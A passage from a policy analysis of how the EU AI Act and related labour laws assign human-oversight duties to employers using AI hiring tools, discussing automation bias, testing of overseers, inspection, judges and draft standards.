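A trading firm has a strong reason to watch its algorithm even without a legal duty, because an error can cost it a fortune in minutes. An employer loses little if its tool rejects a good applicant but the second-best one does the job well. A legal duty is therefore more necessary in hiring than in trading, but it is also harder to enforce, because no office counts the applicants whom a ranking tool has wrongly rejected. Workplace accidents, by contrast, appear in statistics because injured workers go to hospital and employers report injuries.

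Real-time monitoring would also be pointless for most hiring tools. A recruiter does not need an alert within five seconds when rejections can usually wait a day. But for a recruiting agent that sends emails by itself, hard limits and a way to halt all pending actions would be as useful as they are in trading.

The rule that makes trading firms "fully responsible" for software they buy only partly suits other organisations that use AI. A large bank can insist that a vendor explain its trading system, but a shop with eight employees has no such power over the provider of its CV-ranking tool. Making the shop fully responsible without giving it a right to the necessary documentation would punish it for its size. A trading firm that cannot find competent staff can reasonably stay out of algorithmic trading, which is a specialised business, but the shop would still have to hire people if it stopped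 using the tool.

The shop could carry out a more modest duty along the lines of the machinery rules. Before first use and again after a major update, it could check that the tool has the right job description, that the cut-off is one the provider has tested, and that the recruiter can open low-ranked CVs as easily as high-ranked ones. These checks are roughly like a competent person's inspection of a machine guard, and none of them requires access to the model.

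But a guard that is in place will normally protect the worker, while a recruiter who can open the low-ranked CVs may still misjudge them. Anna, the recruiter who added more errors than she corrected, would pass all these checks. The Platform Work Directive's regular evaluation comes closer to addressing this problem, because it examines how decisions affect people as well as the arrangements for making them. Platforms can do this more easily than most employers because they have continuing data on everyone who works for them. A shop that hires three people a year would have too few cases to learn anything from.

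### Proposals to cover all employers

*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) describes gaps in existing laws. The Platform Work Directive covers only platforms, and the AI Act does not cover software outside its definition of AI. The GDPR protects personal data, so an employer can comply with it and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair shifts. The paper cites an October 2026 survey in which 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU said they already used AI or algorithmic management (software that allocates, monitors or judges work).

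The gap in the AI Act may be large. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) reports on an OECD survey in which 67% of American firms used software to sanction workers, compared with 4% in Europe. Most of these tools were not AI. Stan attributes the difference to the law. That is plausible, since most EU countries require a valid reason for dismissal, but the survey cannot separate the effect of rules on algorithms from that of ordinary employment law.

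The European Parliament called for rules on algorithmic management in November 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work*). Its members wanted humans to oversee all such systems and to make all decisions about starting or ending employment, pay and discipline.

The Commission wanted its planned Quality Jobs Act to make automated decisions at work more transparent and "human-centred" (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). It first consulted 34 employers' organisations and trade unions, then held a second round from July to 28 September 2026. In July, Pape noted in a briefing for the Parliament that the Commission might not propose new measures in every area it was considering (*Towards a quality jobs act*, 2026). The European Trade Union Confederation, in a statement published by industriAll Europe, called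 the plans too unambitious and demanded binding legislation.

The Commission is due to present the proposal on 15 December 2026, and journalists have obtained drafts. Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026) describes one that would ban algorithms from dismissing workers and let unions request reviews of flawed systems, with compensation for harm. Stanciuc adds that member states would have to keep employers' use of algorithmic management proportionate, and that analysing workers' brain data would be banned, with some exceptions. The text could still change before the Commission adopts it.

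Aloisi and De Stefano would go further, requiring employers to assess risks before introducing a system and throughout its use, offer independent human review, and suspend systems that do harm. Employers would remain responsible even when a vendor supplies the software, and vendors would remain accountable for its flaws. Workers would also have a right to bargain over a system's design, not just to be told about it shortly before it arrives. They report that in an OECD experiment in three German firms, consulting workers improved job quality while preserving the productivity gains. The sample is small, but the result weakens the assumption that involving workers must slow a business down.

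Greece's labour ministry put a bill before parliament in November 2026 that regulates AI in the labour market as well as platform work, according to *Στη Βουλή το νομοσχέδιο για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία* (Καμήλαλης, 2026). The AI Act permits national laws that protect workers better than it does, so other EU countries could do the same.

The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for applying it came five years later. At the same pace, a Quality Jobs Act would not bind employers until the end of 2031. Even then, it might not help job applicants, because a ban on dismissal by algorithm protects only people who already have a job. Parliament's request also covered the decision to start employment, which the CV-ranking tool influences.

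## Whether a direct duty can be written precisely and checked

From December 2027, an inspector may ask whether the employer using the CV-ranking tool complies with Article 26(2). The recruiter must have the "necessary competence, training and authority" and the "necessary support", but the Act defines none of these. Even if the recruiter opens only ten of 400 CVs, the employer could still produce the recruiter's qualifications, a certificate from a half-day course and a job description that includes the right to overrule the tool.

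A good inspector could also ask the recruiter what the score measures and which applicants the manual warns about, and check whether the course covered real mistakes the tool has made. She could find out whether the recruiter can shortlist a low-ranked applicant without a manager's signature, whether anyone has done so recently, and how the manager reacted. She could also compare the number of applications with the hours on the roster.

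The word "necessary" is hard to apply because nobody has specified how much training or time a recruiter needs. The inspector could describe the employer's arrangements accurately and still not know whether they are lawful.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions:

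- **Causal power.** She can change the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores her decisions.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the risk, and about what she can do, to choose a suitable response. She does not need perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control.** She can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
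- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could meet the other three conditions and use them to reject people of colour whom the system ranked highly.

Both companies contribute to most of these conditions. For the CV-ranking tool, the division looks roughly like this:

| Condition | The provider's part | The employer's part |
|---|---|---|
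| Causal power | A working way to disregard or change the ranking | Permission to use it, and a hiring process that respects the result |
| Epistemic access | Understandable scores and a list of known weaknesses | Knowledge of the job, training, and time to read |
| Self-control | A screen that does not rush or tire the recruiter | Reasonable hours and varied work |
| Fitting intentions | Very little | Choice of recruiter, targets, and protection from reprisals |

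Sterz and colleagues also list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight. Five concern the system's design, six concern the overseer (such as training and motivation), and five concern the working environment (such as time pressure). An employer decides or strongly influences most of the last eleven. That supports giving employers a duty of their own, although counting factors does not show how much each one matters.

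One of the eleven is a conflict between roles, and the paper's example is hiring. A recruiter who must invite the best candidates may also have to prevent unfairness. If the only remedy for an unfair shortlist is to invite applicants who look weaker, the recruiter cannot do both jobs well. An employer could give the fairness check to someone it does not judge on the quality of new hires, but Article 26(2) does not require this.

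Overseers who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention, but if they must file a report after every override, they may let a bad result stand to avoid the paperwork. An inspector who demanded written reasons only for overrides could therefore make oversight worse. It would be safer to ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, including some in which the recruiter agreed with the tool.

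Sterz and colleagues read Article 26(2) as requiring epistemic access and causal power. They find little direct equivalent to fitting intentions in the Act, which regulates actions, not motives. They add that the Act's large fines encourage compliance. But companies pay those fines, not the recruiter. No law can make a recruiter care about rejected applicants, though it could stop her employer from setting targets that penalise her for caring.

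An inspector can use the four conditions to decide what to examine, but they set no threshold for compliance. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because the answer differs between a factory robot and an admissions tool.

### Checklists are cheap and tests are expensive

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check. An auditor can work through a checklist, which might include whether the overseer has had adequate training and been made aware of the tendency to trust AI too much, and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure whether they notice and correct bad results.

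Anna, the invented recruiter who adds more errors than she corrects, could pass every item on that list. She might pass a longer list too, and no list would ever be complete, because an auditor can always add another skill or limit on working hours. Tests would catch her, but they require people who know how to run experiments. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and an employer might have to repeat the test whenever the provider updates the tool or a new recruiter starts.

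Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests in its non-binding guide to human oversight that the system include a "forced error mode", which deliberately produces wrong results to test whether the people using it trust them. The agency also recommends that training end with an assessment of what people have learned.

Such a test needs many cases to give a precise result. Suppose the employer plants 20 wrong rankings and the recruiter catches 12. Her measured catch rate is 60%, but at the usual 95% confidence level her true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. If she catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

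Besides the catch rate, the employer needs to know how often a recruiter reverses correct rankings. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, a recruiter who catches 60% of its errors improves the results only if she reverses fewer than about 3.2% of its correct rankings. The test must therefore include many correct rankings. At the normal error rate, a test with 100 errors needs 2,000 applications. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take 100 hours and cost €3,200, at the €32 an hour used in the Commission's cost study. Planting errors at a higher rate would shorten the test, but a recruiter who kept finding mistakes would become more suspicious than on an ordinary day.

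A large employer could afford €3,200 to test one recruiter, but testing 50 would cost €160,000. Even one test would be disproportionate for a shop that hires three people a year. These sums also leave out the work of deciding which rankings are wrong, and in hiring that is often a matter of opinion.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by testing only where the checklist gives an unclear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible. An employer would find that argument harder to make if it had to write down, before first use, what its recruiters would check and how long they would have.

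### What the records can prove

A court would usually have to decide whether automation bias affected a particular decision, not whether oversight works in general. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier consider how somebody could prove this. One decision is rarely enough evidence, because a recruiter may agree with a wrong ranking for many reasons, and recreating the work as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of oversight, including what overseers learned about the bias and whether the time stamps on their decisions suggest inattention.

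An inspector would hardly need an expert to identify gross neglect. A recruiter who handles 400 applications in a four-hour afternoon has 36 seconds for each. If the tool logs which files people open, and the recruiter never opened 390 of them, the employer cannot claim that anybody reviewed those applicants.

Logs are much weaker evidence of judgement. If a log shows that a recruiter spent three minutes on every CV and agreed with every ranking, the recruiter may have been careful, bored or absent. It is therefore easier to show that oversight did not happen than to show that it was good. This is a reason to base the duty more on time, access and authority, which leave records, and less on whether the overseer was "aware" of anything.

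### Who must make overseers aware of automation bias?

The Act nevertheless relies on awareness. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. The article does not give deployers the same task, even though the bias occurs on their premises.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers already have to address automation bias where they control its causes. Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the "necessary" competence, training and support, and Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act's other rules on oversight should determine what is necessary. Lawmakers considered automation bias important enough to mention in Article 14, so on this reading a deployer that ignores it has not trained its overseers properly. Laux and Ruschemeier call this reading possible and plausible.

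An employer could reply that lawmakers chose to mention automation bias only in the article that addresses providers. That reply is weak on training, because people's tendency to follow rankings is basic knowledge for a recruiter who oversees a ranking tool. The reply is stronger if an authority wants to fine an employer for a heavy workload on the ground that it contributes to the bias. Article 26(2) may cover workload through the word "support", but arguing that overseers must be aware of the bias adds little to that case.

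Laux and Ruschemeier also think a notice on the screen is not enough. They argue that a measure to raise awareness has to work, because Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee effectively, and that biased decisions could be evidence that it did not. That evidence would need careful interpretation, because a recruiter can know about the bias and still give in to it when tired.

An inspector who looked only for automation bias would also miss recruiters who reject good advice, as many did in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Anna's main fault is that she overrules the tool when it is right, and the Act has no term for this. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have left it out because they preferred occasional human error to a shift of power towards machines.

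Passing an inspection under the AI Act would also not settle whether a decision counts as automated under data protection law. In the preprint of the same article, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, after the SCHUFA judgment, a decision can still count as automated under the GDPR even when the provider and deployer have met their oversight duties.

### Judges as overseers

A court that uses AI to help judges research the facts or apply the law is the deployer of a high-risk system, and the judge is the obvious person to oversee it. Judges are experts and have more authority than almost anyone to disagree with its output, but a detailed oversight duty could conflict with their existing duties.

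Judges have a duty to decide independently. Suppose the manual for a risk-scoring tool tells judges to explain in writing whenever they depart from the score. Article 26(1) of the Act requires the court to ensure that they use the tool as instructed, so the court's administrators would have to enforce a step that a software company had added to judicial reasoning. Planting false scores to see which judges follow them would be worse, because administrators would hold records of how each judge decides. In some countries those administrators answer to a ministry of justice. Article 74(8) prohibits market surveillance from interfering with judges acting in their judicial capacity. This protects judges, but it leaves an inspector with little to examine beyond the software and the training.

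Judges must also give both sides a fair hearing. If the manual warns that the score is less reliable for defendants under 21, a good overseer would give it less weight in such cases. But a judge who did so without telling the parties would be relying on information they had no chance to challenge. The court would need to show them the relevant part of the manual.

The timing of the risk score raises a similar problem. Sterz and colleagues note that a high score can anchor a judge, who becomes more likely to see the defendant as dangerous and to notice information that fits that impression. Hiding the score until the overseer has formed a view is harder in court, because a judge is supposed to keep an open mind until the parties have finished. The judge would therefore have to see the score after the hearing, when neither side could comment on it unless the judge reopened the case.

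More fundamentally, tests are difficult because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, nothing outside legal procedure can establish whether a judicial decision was correct. Another court can overturn it, but that is also a legal decision. Researchers can check whether a defendant later reoffended, but this tests a prediction, not whether the sentence was just. A court could still test whether judges notice when an AI summary leaves out a witness statement, because the right answer is known.

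A single detailed rule for all overseers would therefore fit judges badly. Lawmakers could require courts to provide training, time and access to the underlying file, and leave the review of individual decisions to appeal courts.

### What official guidance covers so far

The European Commission has not yet explained what Article 26(2) requires. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk. Arthur Cox reports that, under the draft, human involvement does not affect this classification because it does not change a system's purpose or area of use. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

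The Act's own exceptions are less consistent. One exempts from all of Article 26 certain systems that detect patterns in earlier decisions and are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act sets no standard for this review and that the provider decides for itself whether the exception applies.

The Commission does not appear to have issued guidelines on deployers' oversight duties. In July 2026 it published guidelines that address deployers, but they concern transparency, such as helping people recognise when they are dealing with AI (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*).

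The technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard for the Act, on providers' quality management, in October 2026. The others, including the one on human oversight, were still in development.

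The German edition of the draft oversight standard, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. Its table of contents includes sections on testing for automation bias, overload, training material, the review of oversight assignments and measures that deployers carry out. The draft also distinguishes three kinds of oversight: reviewing results afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. The CV-ranking tool would mostly need the first kind, while a recruiting agent that sends emails might need all three.

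The standard will affect deployers only indirectly. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A provider that follows the finished standard should write a better manual, and Article 26(1) will oblige the employer to follow that manual. But the presumption of compliance covers the system, so the employer cannot use that presumption to prove that its recruiter has enough time.

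Objections about the deployer's role might also have to wait. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that allows the standards bodies to skip the final vote after a positive consultation and deal with comments in the next version. International bodies have also drafted general guidance on human oversight, which was open for comment until February 2026 (DIN, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, 2025).

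National authorities can act sooner, as Spain's AESIA has done by publishing a guide. In it, AESIA treats deployers as responsible for carrying out the provider's oversight measures and for adapting the provider's governance model to their own organisation. It also expects them to run acceptance tests before use. This goes further than the wording of Article 26(2). Because the guide is not binding, a Spanish employer could not be sure that following it would be enough to comply, or that ignoring it would be a breach.

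### Five ways to write the duty

The table compares five rules that lawmakers could choose. The first requires deployers to follow the manual, as in the 2021 draft. The second is the present Article 26, and the third is Parliament's 2023 text. The fourth draws on the Platform Work Directive, and the fifth follows Walter's proposal to rely on oversight only where tests show that it works. Nobody has measured what most of these rules would cost deployers, so the cost entries are estimates.

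| Rule | Clarity | Cost to the deployer | Fit with what the deployer controls | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the manual | High if the manual is specific, very low if it says "as needed" | Whatever the manual requires | Poor, because the provider plans work it cannot see | Easy |
| Present Article 26 | Fair on who oversees, poor on how much they must do | Low to moderate | Good for choosing people, uncertain for workload | Easy for records, hard for adequacy |
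| Parliament's 2023 text | Poor, because "effective supervision" has no measure | Uncertain, possibly high | Good in principle, but "control" is undefined | Hard without experts |
| Explicit staffing and anti-reprisal duties | Good on reprisals, fair on staffing | Moderate, mostly staff time | Very good | Fairly easy for staffing, harder for reprisals |
| Rely on oversight only after testing | Good once somebody sets a pass mark | High | Mixed, because the deployer needs the provider's help | Easy to see that a test took place, hard to see whether it was realistic |

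The manual-based rule is the easiest to check, but an inspector would learn only whether the deployer followed the manual, not whether people were protected. Staffing duties are more closely tied to protection but are hard to write as fixed numbers, because three minutes may be enough for a CV and far too little for a complicated benefit claim. Lawmakers could instead require each deployer to record, before first use, which cases people will review, how much time they will have and who may overrule the system. The employer with the CV-ranking tool might commit to reading the 100 highest-ranked applications and 20 random others, at three minutes each. That makes six hours for each vacancy, which an inspector can compare with the roster and the log.

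An employer could also commit in its plan to spending only ten seconds on each CV, and then comply fully. The authority would therefore need the power to reject inadequate plans, and a general standard for judging them, like Parliament's "effective supervision". That standard would be vague, but it would be much easier to apply to a written plan with numbers than to whatever the employer says after a complaint.

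Reprisals are easy to prohibit but hard to prove, because a manager who dislikes an overseer's overrides can give another reason for denying a promotion. EU discrimination law handles a similar problem by requiring the employer to disprove discrimination once the worker has shown facts that suggest it. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to reprisals against overseers.

Compulsory testing makes most sense where a deployer handles many similar cases and later learns the right answer. A hospital that reads thousands of scans a year can compare its radiologists' decisions with later biopsy results. A shop that hires three people a year would have to rely on tests that the provider ran with larger customers.
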